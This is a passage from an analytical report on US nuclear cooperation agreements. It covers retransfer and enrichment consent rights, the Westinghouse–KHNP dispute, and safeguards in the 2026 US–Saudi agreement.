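Neither Greenberg nor Kerr and Nikitin say how many requests the United States refused, delayed or approved with conditions. The Energy Department's files may contain a count, but the Federal Register cannot provide one, because the department publishes a notice together with its finding that the transfer is acceptable. A request that the department refuses, or that the applicant withdraws, may therefore leave no public notice.

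The surviving evidence suggests that outright refusals were uncommon before 1978, but it provides little information about the years since. Delay may have been a bigger complaint. In his 1981 policy, Reagan told officials to take "expeditious action" on requests, which would make little sense if approvals were already quick. The conditions attached to consent are easier to document. The Swedish and Norwegian consents, for example, named the plants and withheld approval for the plutonium's return.

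The consent right may deter some transfers even if Washington rarely refuses a request. Governments may avoid asking for transfers that they expect Washington to reject, and informal talks can change a request before anyone files it. Without records of those talks, nobody can tell whether a low refusal rate would reflect deterrence or automatic approval.

### When the recipient adapts the technology

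Exported uranium remains uranium, but a recipient can modify a reactor design so much that it and the supplier disagree about whose design it is. South Korea learned from American designs, developed its own and began to sell reactors abroad. Westinghouse, which now owns those American designs, competes for the same contracts.

The Korean legal analysis *웨스팅하우스 v. 한전·한수원 분쟁의 비판적 분석* ("A critical analysis of the Westinghouse v. KEPCO and KHNP dispute") traces the conflict to a 1987 technology agreement with the US company Combustion Engineering. That agreement required US approval before the Korean side re-exported the technology. A further licence followed in 1997. According to World Nuclear News' *US court dismisses Westinghouse case against Korea*, South Korea's main export model, the APR1400, originated in Combustion Engineering's System 80+ design, which Westinghouse acquired in 2000.

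Section 123's rule for things that a partner builds with US know-how applies only to sensitive nuclear technology. That category does not include ordinary power-reactor designs, so Westinghouse relied on Part 810 instead.

In October 2022, with Poland close to a preliminary deal with KHNP, Westinghouse sued KHNP and its parent, Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), in the federal district court in Washington. According to S&P Global's *US nuclear firm Westinghouse sues South Korean supplier over Poland reactor deal* (2022), Westinghouse asked the court to declare that the APR1400 contains US-origin technology subject to Part 810, and to stop KHNP from sharing controlled information with Poland, the Czech Republic or Saudi Arabia. Westinghouse said KHNP had accepted the need for Westinghouse's help when it sold four APR1400s to the United Arab Emirates.

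KHNP replied that Westinghouse had helped only in the early stages and that the model it was offering the Czechs was its own. Such a dispute has no simple resolution under Part 810, which sets no minimum percentage of US content below which the controls stop applying. The Energy Department judges each case on its facts, so a company cannot calculate how much of a design it must replace to avoid the controls.

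KHNP also tried to deal with the Energy Department directly. Asia Business Daily's *US Government Halts Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power's Czech Nuclear Plant Export* reports that KHNP submitted information on its Czech bid in December 2022. The Czech Republic was on the list of generally authorised destinations, so the rules required only a report. The department rejected the submission in January 2023 because only a US person could file it. KHNP therefore needed a rival's cooperation to file, even though Washington had no general objection to sending reactor technology to the Czech Republic.

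The lawsuit failed in September 2023. Cooley and Andersen (2026), in *When Export Controls Meet IP*, explain that Westinghouse had deliberately kept its rights under the 1997 licence out of the case. It argued instead that the Energy Department could hold it liable for unauthorised transfers, so it should be able to prevent them. KHNP argued that only the US Attorney General could bring such a case. The judge found that Part 810 gave Westinghouse no right enforceable in court, and did not decide whether the APR1400 contained US technology.

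The Korea Times (2023) reported that Westinghouse appealed and continued a separate arbitration, which it called the "principal" dispute, over the use of its intellectual property outside Korea. When the Czech utility ČEZ chose KHNP to build two reactors at Dukovany, Westinghouse (2024) protested to the Czech competition authority. It argued that KHNP could not sublicense the design without Westinghouse's consent and that only Westinghouse could obtain US export approval.

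The companies settled on 16 January 2025, before the arbitrators ruled. US Energy Secretary Granholm (2025) welcomed the deal in *Signing of the Settlement Agreement between Westinghouse, Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO)* and said it could open the way to "hundreds of billions of dollars in cooperative projects". The appeals court dismissed the remaining case in February.

The companies kept the terms confidential, but Korean media later reported them. Asia Business Daily's *Provision of Work and Services to Westinghouse for 50 Years* reported that for each reactor South Korea exports over 50 years, the Korean companies would buy $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse and pay it a $175 million technology fee. Financial News added that Westinghouse would have to verify future exports of small modular reactors. Blue Roof Politics' *Secret Deal Takes the Shine Off South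 Korea’s Nuclear Export* reported that KHNP had also agreed to stay out of North America and Europe, except for the Czech Republic. Lawmakers from South Korea's Democratic Party called the agreement a "slave contract", and the payments are hard to reconcile with KHNP's claim to technological independence.

Westinghouse thus appears to have gained through bargaining what it could not get in court. Its leverage came partly from a rule meant to prevent proliferation, yet the reported restrictions follow commercial interests. They exclude KHNP from most of Europe, where the proliferation risk is comparatively low, but not from Saudi Arabia, which Westinghouse had named in its lawsuit. A private settlement cannot waive US government approval where Part 810 requires it, so any screening of a sale to Saudi Arabia for proliferation risk would still be up to the government.

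## Consent to enrichment and reprocessing

Retransfer consent governs where US-supplied material may go. The United States also has a right of consent over whether the recipient may enrich or reprocess the material at home. Both processes can turn a civilian fuel supply into bomb material, so this right has been harder to negotiate than retransfer consent, and it helped delay the Saudi agreement for more than a decade.

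### What counts as an alteration

Kerr and Nikitin describe the right as US consent to any "alteration in form or content" of US-linked material, though what the phrase covers depends on the material. A recipient needs approval to enrich or reprocess any US-linked material. For plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched above 20 percent and anything that has been in a reactor, it also needs approval for other changes, such as turning plutonium oxide into metal or cutting up a used fuel rod.

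A recipient can therefore press fresh, low-enriched uranium into pellets and assemble them into fuel without asking for US consent. It can also convert natural uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, because natural uranium that has never been in a reactor is not on the restricted list. Conversion is the last step before enrichment, so a country could stockpile feed material before it had to ask for US consent.

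Read literally, the phrase could stop a recipient from running its own reactor, because fuel becomes restricted once irradiation starts and each day in the reactor changes its content. Negotiators write exceptions to avoid this. The 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, for example, exempts irradiation. It also exempts "post-irradiation examination" (laboratory tests on used fuel) if both governments agree.

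### The timely warning test

For reprocessing at newer plants, the 1978 act makes approval depend mainly on timely warning of a diversion. The test compares two periods, both of which start when someone diverts the material:

warning time = time needed to make a weapon − time needed to detect the diversion

Suppose inspectors check a site every 30 days, and the recipient takes some material the day after a check. The United States learns of it 29 days later. If the material is used fuel, the recipient still has to separate the plutonium and might need 90 days in all to make a weapon, which leaves the United States 61 days to respond. If the plutonium is already separated and the recipient needs only 20 days, it could finish the weapon nine days before the inspectors return. These figures are invented, but they show why reprocessing needs its own test. Reprocessing lets the recipient legally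 complete one of the slowest steps towards a weapon in advance.

More frequent inspections help only if the measurements are good enough to reveal a loss. If a plant separates 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and its accounts are uncertain by 1 percent, 50 kg, enough for several bombs, could disappear without a clear shortfall.

The act doesn't define "well in advance" in days or weeks. It also makes warning the foremost consideration but not the only one, so officials can consider other factors, such as the recipient's record. They can therefore approve a plant in an allied country that they might reject elsewhere.

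The stricter rules in Section 131, including the timely warning test, cover reprocessing and the plutonium it produces, but not enrichment. A request to enrich US-supplied uranium goes through the ordinary procedure for subsequent arrangements, whose main test is the "not inimical" finding. Enrichment in Saudi Arabia would therefore face a weaker legal test than a new reprocessing plant in Japan.

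### Four forms of consent

| Form | When the United States decides | What the recipient may do without asking again | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case consent | At each request | Nothing beyond that request | The default under Section 123 |
| Advance consent | Once, for a whole class of acts | Anything within the agreed programme | Japan, 1988 |
| Consent tied to named facilities | Once for each plant or group of plants | Reprocess at those plants, on agreed conditions | India, 2010 |
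| Renunciation by the recipient | No request should arise | Nothing, even with material from other suppliers | United Arab Emirates, 2009 |

Case-by-case consent gives the United States the most control, but it makes investment difficult. A reprocessing plant has to run for decades to recover its cost. If its owner needs a new US approval every year and expects a 5 percent chance of refusal each time, the chance of 25 approvals in a row is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 percent, assuming the decisions are independent. Few utilities would build on those terms, so the consent requirement can discourage reprocessing even if Washington has never refused a request.

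Advance consent removes the recipient's uncertainty about whether the United States will approve each request, but it also means the United States gives up deciding case by case. Whether that is a bad bargain for Washington depends on what it gets in return.

### Japan and India

Japan's previous agreement with the United States dated from 1968, ten years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. Its replacement contains the act's terms, including the US right of return. It also gave Japan advance consent to reprocess spent fuel at home and to ship it to Europe. The United States appears to have given this consent partly in exchange for its new rights.

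This consent reduced US flexibility. The United States can suspend it only under strict limits, which would hardly allow suspension over a growing plutonium stock or a delay in building the reactors meant to use the plutonium. The United States could instead give notice to end the whole agreement, but that would be a clumsy way to object to one plant because it would threaten all nuclear trade with a close ally.

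US consent for India has more conditions. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the 2008 agreement allows India to reprocess US-linked material, but only after it builds a new national facility under IAEA safeguards. On 30 July 2010, the two governments signed an arrangement setting out procedures for two new plants. The arrangement provides for US officials to inspect the plants' physical protection and receive information about it, whereas the agreements GAO examined generally did not.

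India needs a further arrangement to reprocess fuel from US-supplied reactors at any plant not already approved, and that arrangement must go to Congress. Congress had 30 days of continuous session to block the 2010 arrangement by joint resolution and did not do so. Naming the approved plants preserves US influence over expansion, but less so over what happens inside those plants.

India obtained this consent before it had bought anything. The Arms Control Association (2026) recalls that the Bush administration promoted the agreement as a route to reactor sales, but no US company has sold India a reactor since. The United States made a valuable concession without getting the commercial benefit it expected. The plants have no fuel to reprocess from reactors sold under the agreement, so the arrangement's conditions have not been seriously tested.

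### South Korea's deferred decision

South Korea's 2015 agreement with the United States postpones the decision on enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association, it provides a way for South Korea to enrich uranium to less than 20 percent if a high-level commission of the two governments agrees. The agreement runs until November 2035 and then renews for five years at a time.

For ten years the United States opposed any use of this option. President Trump reversed that position in November 2025, and the US and South Korean governments are now negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme. The Arms Control Association reports that the programme will not include any transfer of US technology, so South Korea would have to develop its own or find another source.

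The text of the agreement did not change in 2025. A deferred decision protects the United States only as long as its government wants to refuse, and a new president can reverse that position without returning to Congress for a new agreement. Washington can still set conditions in the current talks, for instance on the size of the plant or the level of enrichment, but it is bargaining after dropping its objection in principle.

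### The Emirati renunciation

The Emirati commitment goes much further than a consent right. The United Arab Emirates "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" or carry out activities there related to enrichment or reprocessing. It therefore may not enrich there even with uranium and centrifuges bought elsewhere, which an ordinary consent right would allow. However, the commitment applies only within its territory and would not by itself stop the country from buying enrichment services abroad.

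The agreement also lets the United States end cooperation and demand its exports back if the Emirates break this promise. The Emirates had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before receiving any US nuclear exports under the agreement, which they did in December 2010.

President Obama told Congress in 2009 that the UAE agreement, later known as the "gold standard", could be a model for the region. The administration soon found that other partners would not accept the same terms. After a review in 2013, it decided to consider each country individually. Vietnam's 2014 agreement has only a sentence in the preamble stating that Vietnam intends to rely on the international market for fuel. Kerr and Nikitin describe this as a political commitment, so Vietnam could change its mind without breaking a binding promise.

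For the supplier, renunciation is the most reliable of the four forms, because it does not depend on later administrations refusing requests. But the Emirates' renunciation is conditional. The Arms Control Association points to a clause that lets them reopen the agreement if another state in the region gets better terms, and the Saudi agreement may give them grounds to use it.

### How the Saudi agreement came about

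Saudi Arabia has openly sought enrichment since at least September 2019, when Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, the new energy minister, announced plans to enrich uranium for the kingdom's future reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* quotes him: "We want to go for the full cycle". *Saudi Arabia Seeks to Enrich Uranium* (Bugos 2019) reported that Rick Perry, energy secretary in the first Trump administration, had delivered a letter demanding that the kingdom refrain from both enrichment and reprocessing in exchange for US technology.

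Members of both parties in Congress supported that demand. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, and the Democrat Edward Markey wrote a bill, which did not pass, that would have required Saudi Arabia to renounce both activities and adopt an Additional Protocol. By 2026 Rubio was Secretary of State and had co-signed the memorandum to the President on an agreement that contained neither condition. Markey led the attempt to block the agreement.

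The policy had changed by November 2025, when the White House announced a framework for cooperation. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in a television interview that there was "no enrichment" in the deal, but Arms Control Today found it unclear whether he meant the framework or the agreement still to come. In a report to Congress that month, the administration acknowledged that the agreement would not meet the gold standard, according to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026).

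Trump approved the text on 16 July 2026. Wright signed it on 20 July and Prince Abdulaziz on 22 July. The next day Trump wrote that the agreement was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The text contains no such condition, and the administration sent it to Congress unchanged on 24 August.

The agreement was not yet in force on 8 December, when the Senate declined to take up the resolution against it. Al-Monitor's *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that three Republicans, Rand Paul, John Kennedy and Susan Collins, voted with most Democrats. Even if the agreement takes effect on schedule, trade may not follow. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) notes that White House officials still say cooperation will go ahead only if the kingdom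 joins the accords. It adds that the Democratic Congress taking office in January could make the agreement hard to carry out.

### What the Saudi text allows

The agreement keeps the usual rule that Saudi Arabia needs prior US approval for reprocessing. The enrichment clause, which is more unusual, covers uranium that the United States transfers under the agreement and uranium produced by transferred equipment. This uranium "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after they complete a Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study.

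The study will start as soon as the agreement takes effect and last two years. It will cover whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would make commercial sense, whether the IAEA could apply safeguards to it, and how much it would increase the risk of proliferation. The two governments will also look for enrichment technologies that companies could develop or demonstrate in the United States and then deploy in Saudi Arabia. Afterwards, they will consult on transferring sensitive facilities or technology.

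The agreement initially limits Saudi Arabia to enriching uranium to 5 percent uranium-235. The governments can raise the limit to as much as 20 percent, but only after a second joint study devoted to enrichment at that level. The higher limit would allow production of high-assay low-enriched uranium, which some advanced and small reactors use. Some accounts of the agreement give the limit as 5 percent and others as 20 percent. Both figures come from the text sent to Congress, House Document 119-191, which the Arms Control Association describes in detail.

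Raising the enrichment ceiling from 5 to 20 percent is the more dangerous step. Enriching 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to 5 percent leaves 140 atoms, of which 132 must still be removed to reach weapons grade. Starting from 20 percent, only 27 must be removed, about four-fifths fewer. The Center on Global Energy Policy warns that a covert plant could produce weapons-usable uranium very quickly if it started with 19.9 percent material diverted from a declared plant.

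Even the lower limit allows a lot of progress towards weapons grade. By the same count, a plant that stops at 5 percent has already removed 860 of the 992 atoms that must be removed to reach weapons grade. *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, makes the same point in terms of effort. The limit still matters because inspectors could see a breach, as long as they had access to the plant.

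### The "black box"

Press reports before and after the signing described a "black box" plant on Saudi soil, which American operators would run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal*, a US consortium was expected to own, guard and physically manage the technology.

The agreement sets out no such arrangement, as FDD points out. It does forbid the transfer of Restricted Data, which includes undisclosed information about enrichment. In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, Nephew (2026) argues that this amounts to a black-box requirement, because no American could lawfully tell the Saudis how the enrichment process works.

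This reading is reasonable for secret designs, but a ban on sharing information does not determine who owns the plant, who guards it, or what happens to the machines if relations break down. Two classified side letters may cover some of these points. Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat who has read the classified material, says it includes a blank page labelled "to be filled in later". In *Congressman Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal* (2026), Sherman argues that Congress has therefore not received the whole agreement, though the law requires it.

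The Arms Control Association doubts that a black box would keep the plant's technology secret. Information could leak during the joint study, or through the Saudi nuclear regulator, which may need to know how the plant works to license it. The kingdom would also have to describe the plant to the IAEA. A black box protects know-how better than equipment. If Saudi Arabia nationalised the plant, it would have working centrifuges and a stock of enriched uranium, even if its engineers needed time to understand the machines.

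The Arms Control Association says that the United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, either directly or in a black box.

### Whether the Saudi terms are adequate

In July, when only press accounts were available, Nephew criticised the deal and concluded that Congress should probably seek amendments. Nephew revised that assessment in several respects after the official text was released. The study has to consider proliferation and US national interests as well as economics, and it also covers conversion, which Section 123 does not restrict for natural uranium. Nephew also argues that the United States will have an effective veto over Saudi nuclear projects because the agreement relies heavily on US suppliers. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) likewise favours approval, with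 measures to reduce the risks.

Section 123 requires every agreement to include a veto over US-linked uranium, so the veto in the Saudi text is not a concession. The Saudi text adds a timetable for considering enrichment and a commitment to discuss enrichment technology. Both make a favourable decision more likely than under a standard agreement, which does not promise that a partner's request will be considered.

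Nephew has a stronger argument about the agreement's supplier clause, which could cover uranium that an ordinary consent right does not. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "Qualified Suppliers" on reactors, fuel and "all other aspects of the nuclear fuel cycle". These are mainly companies with US licences or US government support, although the two governments can add others in writing. If the clause applies to all Saudi nuclear activities, building an enrichment plant with Chinese help would violate the agreement. If it covers only projects under the agreement, Saudi Arabia could still enrich its own uranium without US consent.

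The Wall Street Journal's reporting supports the second reading. It reported that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free after ten years to pursue it alone or with another country. The ten-year term is not in the public text and may be in a side letter. If the term exists, a US refusal would only delay Saudi enrichment, and the kingdom would be under less pressure to accept strict conditions.

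Critics also object to the inspection terms. In *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the Arms Control Association objects that the United States would support enrichment in a country that has threatened to build nuclear weapons and refuses an Additional Protocol. A bilateral safeguards agreement substitutes for the protocol but applies only to sites of US-Saudi cooperation. A consent right is least effective against a hidden plant that the recipient never asks permission to build, and the bilateral agreement also does least to address that case.

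The Saudi arrangement also conflicts with international guidelines. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members include the United States, Russia and China, agreed to supply enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol in force. "Pending this", a recipient may rely on other suitable safeguards agreements, including regional arrangements approved by the IAEA's board. Washington could argue that the bilateral agreement qualifies, since the board must approve it. But "pending" implies that the protocol will follow, and Saudi Arabia has refused it. The guidelines are not binding, and the administration's proliferation assessment does not discuss the discrepancy.

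Supporters reply that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to Russia or China. FDD finds no public evidence that either has offered the kingdom enrichment or conversion. Russia also has a commercial reason not to, because its state nuclear company, Rosatom, prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime. The more serious risk may be that both start offering enrichment after the United States does.

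The agreement could also complicate talks with Iran. The Arms Control Association reports that Trump has sought a 15- to 20-year suspension of Iranian enrichment, which will be harder to justify if Iran's main regional rival might start enriching within a few years. Members of both parties in Congress have raised this objection. Davenport cites Republican senator John Barrasso, who warned that the agreement would make it harder to get Iran to give up enrichment.

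### When the United States would use its leverage

The Saudi agreement does not give advance consent. The United States can complete the study, decide that enrichment is a bad idea and refuse. On paper, it has kept more leverage than it did with Japan or India.

The timing makes refusal less likely than the text suggests. Saudi Arabia has not yet chosen a supplier for its first two power reactors, and the Arms Control Association lists bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but none from American companies. Saudi Arabia could hold back contracts with US companies until it knows the result of the study. The administration has promoted the agreement as a multi-billion-dollar opportunity for those companies, so it would have a commercial reason to consent while it is supposed to be judging the proliferation risk.

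Sherman complains that Trump alone, not Congress, will decide whether Saudi Arabia has met the conditions for enrichment. Sherman is largely right about Congress, because the ordinary procedure for later approvals gives it no vote on enrichment. Sharing Restricted Data would be different, since the current text forbids it and so the governments would have to amend the agreement. But the decision on enrichment may not fall to Trump, because if the agreement takes effect on 14 December 2026 and the study lasts the full two years, the study will end about five weeks before the next president takes office.

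Withdrawing consent once a plant is running would be much harder than refusing it at the start, because the United States would be asking its partner to shut down an expensive facility, and perhaps asking an American operator to abandon its investment. The best time to set conditions on ownership, enrichment levels and inspection is therefore before construction. A written schedule of conditions, agreed before the study begins, would give Saudi Arabia some of the predictability of advance consent without committing the United States to approve a plant that fails to meet them.

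## Fallback safeguards when international inspection stops

A consent right works only if someone can tell when the recipient has acted without consent. For most US partners, that job falls to IAEA inspectors, who work under an agreement between the recipient and the agency. The United States is not a party to that agreement and cannot keep it in force. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, the agency now monitors the country mainly by satellite, and in November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported an extension to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Fallback clauses in 123 agreements are meant for cases where IAEA inspections stop.

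### What the clause requires

The usual clause takes effect if the IAEA is not applying its safeguards or will not apply them. The two governments must then arrange replacement safeguards that follow the agency's methods and give equivalent assurance. The supplier may inspect, or the two governments may agree on another inspector. Equivalent assurance implies similar access, including to the operator's records and the nuclear material.

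A fallback clause is needed because the Section 123 guarantee requires safeguards for as long as the partner holds the items, while a comprehensive IAEA safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member can leave the treaty with three months' notice. The guarantee would still cover the reactor and its plutonium, but there would be no inspector to carry it out. The survival terms in the Japanese and Euratom agreements settle how long safeguards must last, but not who applies them.

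Inspections could stop even if the recipient has done nothing wrong, for example if war keeps inspectors away from a site. The Congressional Research Service cites researchers who attributed more than 1,200 missile and rocket attacks on Saudi energy and government sites to Iran and Iran-backed groups between February and May 2026. The statutory right of return would not help, because war damage is not one of its triggers. A fallback clause would apply, but American inspectors would face the same danger.

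Fallback safeguards differ from the other ways of checking on a nuclear programme:

| | Who gathers the information | What they can examine | If the IAEA leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IAEA safeguards | The IAEA | Mainly declared nuclear material and the sites that hold it | They stop |
| Additional Protocol | The IAEA | Also supporting sites without nuclear material, and undeclared sites that raise questions | It stops |
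| Fallback safeguards | The supplier or another agreed inspector | Items that the 123 agreement covers | They should begin |
| National intelligence | The supplier's own agencies | Whatever they can observe without the recipient's permission | It continues |

Inspectors can weigh the plutonium in a storeroom if the recipient lets them in. Intelligence agencies may find a hidden building, but they cannot weigh plutonium by satellite.

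A country can also stop applying the Additional Protocol while ordinary inspection continues. Iran applied the protocol from 2016 until 2021, according to *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026). Its ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in force, so a fallback clause tied to ordinary safeguards would not have taken effect, even though the IAEA had lost its best means of looking for undeclared nuclear work.

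The United States had no 123 agreement in force with Iran or North Korea when each cut back inspection, so it could not use a modern fallback clause in the two best-known cases of lost IAEA access.

### What a replacement inspector would need

A duty to agree on new inspections is weaker than a right to start them. A recipient that has just expelled inspectors has little reason to agree quickly on terms for new ones. In the earlier example of timely warning, a recipient needed 90 days to turn used fuel into a weapon. If negotiations over replacement inspectors took 120 days, it could finish the weapon a month before inspectors returned. The United States would know that inspection had stopped, which is itself a warning, but not whether the recipient had taken any material. A clause that let the supplier's inspectors enter while the two governments settled the details would avoid that delay.

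The new inspectors would also need a starting inventory. If they counted 190 kg of plutonium in a store, they would not know that 10 kg was missing unless they knew the store had held 200 kg. The United States had no such inventory at the time of GAO's 2011 audit, and the IAEA normally keeps its own figures confidential. A workable clause would therefore have to give the supplier the IAEA's last verified figures, or at least the operator's records.

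Fallback inspection is also harder when material is mixed. In the earlier reactor example, the United States had rights over 60 percent of a batch of plutonium, and inspectors cannot verify 60 percent of a mixture without measuring the rest. The recipient would have to let them inspect its whole stock, including plutonium over which the United States has no rights. If Australia had rights over some of it, Australia could ask to send inspectors too. One joint team would be simpler, but the suppliers would have to agree on it before international inspection stopped.

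Staffing is another constraint. GAO counted 55 US security visits between 1994 and 2010, or about three a year across all partners. Monthly inspections at ten sites would take 120 visits a year, nearly 40 times as many. A supplier could probably inspect one research reactor itself, but replacing the IAEA across a large civilian programme would require a new inspectorate.

When exporting to a nuclear-weapon state, the supplier may need its own checks from the start. Section 123 does not require these states to accept IAEA safeguards on their whole civilian programme, so some plants may never have international inspections for the supplier to replace. When Congress considered the 1985 agreement with China, it required certification that China was meeting certain non-proliferation conditions before export licences could be issued (Arms Control Association, 2026). This gave the United States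 some leverage while it could still withhold the goods.

### The Saudi bilateral safeguards agreement

The IAEA already inspects in Saudi Arabia, and the dispute there is over how much more access it should have. In July 2026, the kingdom signed a bilateral safeguards agreement with the United States, alongside the 123 agreement, instead of adopting an Additional Protocol. The IAEA will carry out the extra inspections.

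The agency's 35-nation Board of Governors must approve the arrangement. The text was before the board on 18 November, when Grossi defended it at a press conference. Board approval also matters commercially. Davenport (2026) reports in *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* that the administration told Congress no nuclear material, equipment or components would go to Saudi Arabia under the 123 agreement until the bilateral agreement was in force. The 123 agreement could therefore take effect in December 2026 with no shipments yet allowed.

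The new measures add to an existing comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2009) records that Saudi Arabia signed it in June 2005, and the Congressional Research Service says it has applied since 2009. Until 2024, however, a "small quantities protocol" suspended most of the agreement's procedures, as such protocols do for countries with very little nuclear activity. Saudi Arabia gave up this exemption in 2024, the year to which the Arms Control Association mistakenly dates the agreement itself. The IAEA therefore has little experience of full inspection in the kingdom.

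The bilateral agreement applies to "covered sites". All conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and related research under the 123 agreement must take place at one of them. According to the Arms Control Association, Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA:

- a list of the covered sites, with the use and contents of each building where cooperative work takes place
- a description of fuel-cycle research at those sites
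- details of any manufacture of nuclear-related equipment connected with the cooperation
- information on nuclear imports from the United States, including where the items are, and on exports of covered material
- a ten-year plan for its nuclear fuel cycle.

The kingdom has 180 days to supply this information and must update it every year. The ten-year plan could be particularly useful because inspectors could compare it with what the kingdom later buys and builds.

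Inspectors may go anywhere on a covered site to check that the information is correct and complete. They must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, as in the IAEA's model Additional Protocol. They may also take environmental samples at particular locations. Dust wiped from a surface can contain uranium particles that show how far a plant has enriched its material, even after the operator has removed the uranium. The agency decides how often to use this access but must keep it to the minimum consistent with the agreement's purpose.

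At a covered enrichment plant, then, the inspectors would have much of what an Additional Protocol would give them. The differences are greater elsewhere:

| Activity or place | Saudi bilateral agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment or reprocessing in cooperation with the United States | Short-notice access | Short-notice access |
| Enrichment or reprocessing by Saudi Arabia alone | No extra access; ordinary safeguards still apply | Extra information and access |
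| Uranium mining and milling by Saudi Arabia alone | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| A centrifuge workshop with no nuclear material | Access only if it is on a covered site | Covered |
| An undeclared site that raises questions | Consultation | A right to request access |

AGSI writes that other future Saudi nuclear facilities would be outside the verification provisions, but this is true only of the additional bilateral checks. The comprehensive safeguards agreement would still require Saudi Arabia to declare an enrichment plant that it built alone and to let the IAEA inspect it.

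Mining and milling are harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service says the comprehensive agreement requires Saudi Arabia to declare a uranium mill. The Arms Control Association treats mines and mills as sites that inspectors reach through the Additional Protocol, because uranium ore does not count as nuclear material for safeguards. Even if Saudi Arabia had to declare a mill, inspectors would not necessarily have access to it. Without access, they might not know how much ore concentrate Saudi Arabia held, and a hidden enrichment plant would need an uncounted source of uranium.

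### A duty to consult

Suppose inspectors take samples at a covered plant licensed to enrich uranium to 5 percent and find particles enriched to 30 percent. The operator says the particles arrived on second-hand equipment. To test this explanation, the inspectors want to visit the warehouse 50 km away where the equipment was stored. Under an Additional Protocol, the IAEA could request access to the warehouse, and Saudi Arabia would be obliged to provide it or, if it could not, to satisfy the agency by other means.

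Under the bilateral agreement, by contrast, if a visit to a covered site does not resolve the agency's question, the United States and Saudi Arabia "agree to immediately consult with the Agency" on how to resolve it "without delay". This commits them to act quickly but not to open the warehouse. Saudi Arabia could attend every meeting, propose an exchange of documents and still keep the inspectors out, without clearly breaking the agreement. A fallback clause that only required the parties to consult on new inspections would have the same weakness.

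The agency's one other legal route would be to request a special inspection, which comprehensive safeguards agreements allow at places beyond those it routinely visits. It requested one in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. Inspectors could therefore seek access to the warehouse, but only through an exceptional and confrontational procedure, whereas an Additional Protocol would provide a more routine one.

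The unclassified proliferation assessment notes that Saudi Arabia declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near Al Uyaynah. The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that the country has engaged in illicit nuclear work, but the bilateral agreement would give inspectors little help in confirming or refuting such reports.

### Whether the substitute is good enough

The administration defends the bilateral agreement by citing what it adds to ordinary safeguards. In May, before the text was public, the State Department said the draft reflected a shared commitment to "strong nuclear safety, security, and nonproliferation standards" (The Star, *US nuclear power pact with Saudi Arabia lacks strict guardrails, letter says*, 2026). By July, officials were saying that the supplementary safeguards more than made up for any shortcomings (Leber and Menton, *What We Know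 About the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

Grossi has given the arrangement qualified support. In September he said that the agency's powers over enrichment, conversion and reprocessing would be "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol, though he called the protocol the "ideal setup". In November he described the result as "very satisfactory" for this particular agreement. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Grossi is running for UN secretary-general and needs the support or acquiescence of the United States, which is a reason for some caution about his praise. His comparison still fits the terms for covered sites, though it does not extend to the rest of the country.

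Nephew's better argument for the agreement is that the United States will have a say in where Saudi Arabia puts its nuclear facilities. If nearly every Saudi project involves US suppliers, nearly every important site will be covered, and the gap between the bilateral agreement and the protocol will be small for declared activities. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, also links how well the special provisions will work to the extent of US involvement, but treats this as an open question. The public text does not settle how much Saudi Arabia must buy from US suppliers. Menton adds that the same substitute may be inadequate in a country that also works with other suppliers.

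FDD (2026) and the Arms Control Association, concerned about a secret programme, both object that the bilateral agreement gives the IAEA no right to visit undeclared sites. The administration's proliferation assessment describes the agreement's purpose as "added confidence against the possible diversion" of material. Diversion means taking material from a declared plant, and guarding against it does little to reveal a hidden one. The lack of access to undeclared sites seems the more important gap for a country whose crown prince has said it would match an Iranian bomb.

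The administration has also had trouble explaining how unusual the exception is. At a press conference, Energy Secretary Wright appeared to say that only two US nuclear partners had adopted the Additional Protocol. Menton points out that only two, Argentina and Brazil, have not, and that both belong to a regional safeguards system that works with the IAEA. Saudi Arabia has no comparable regional arrangement.

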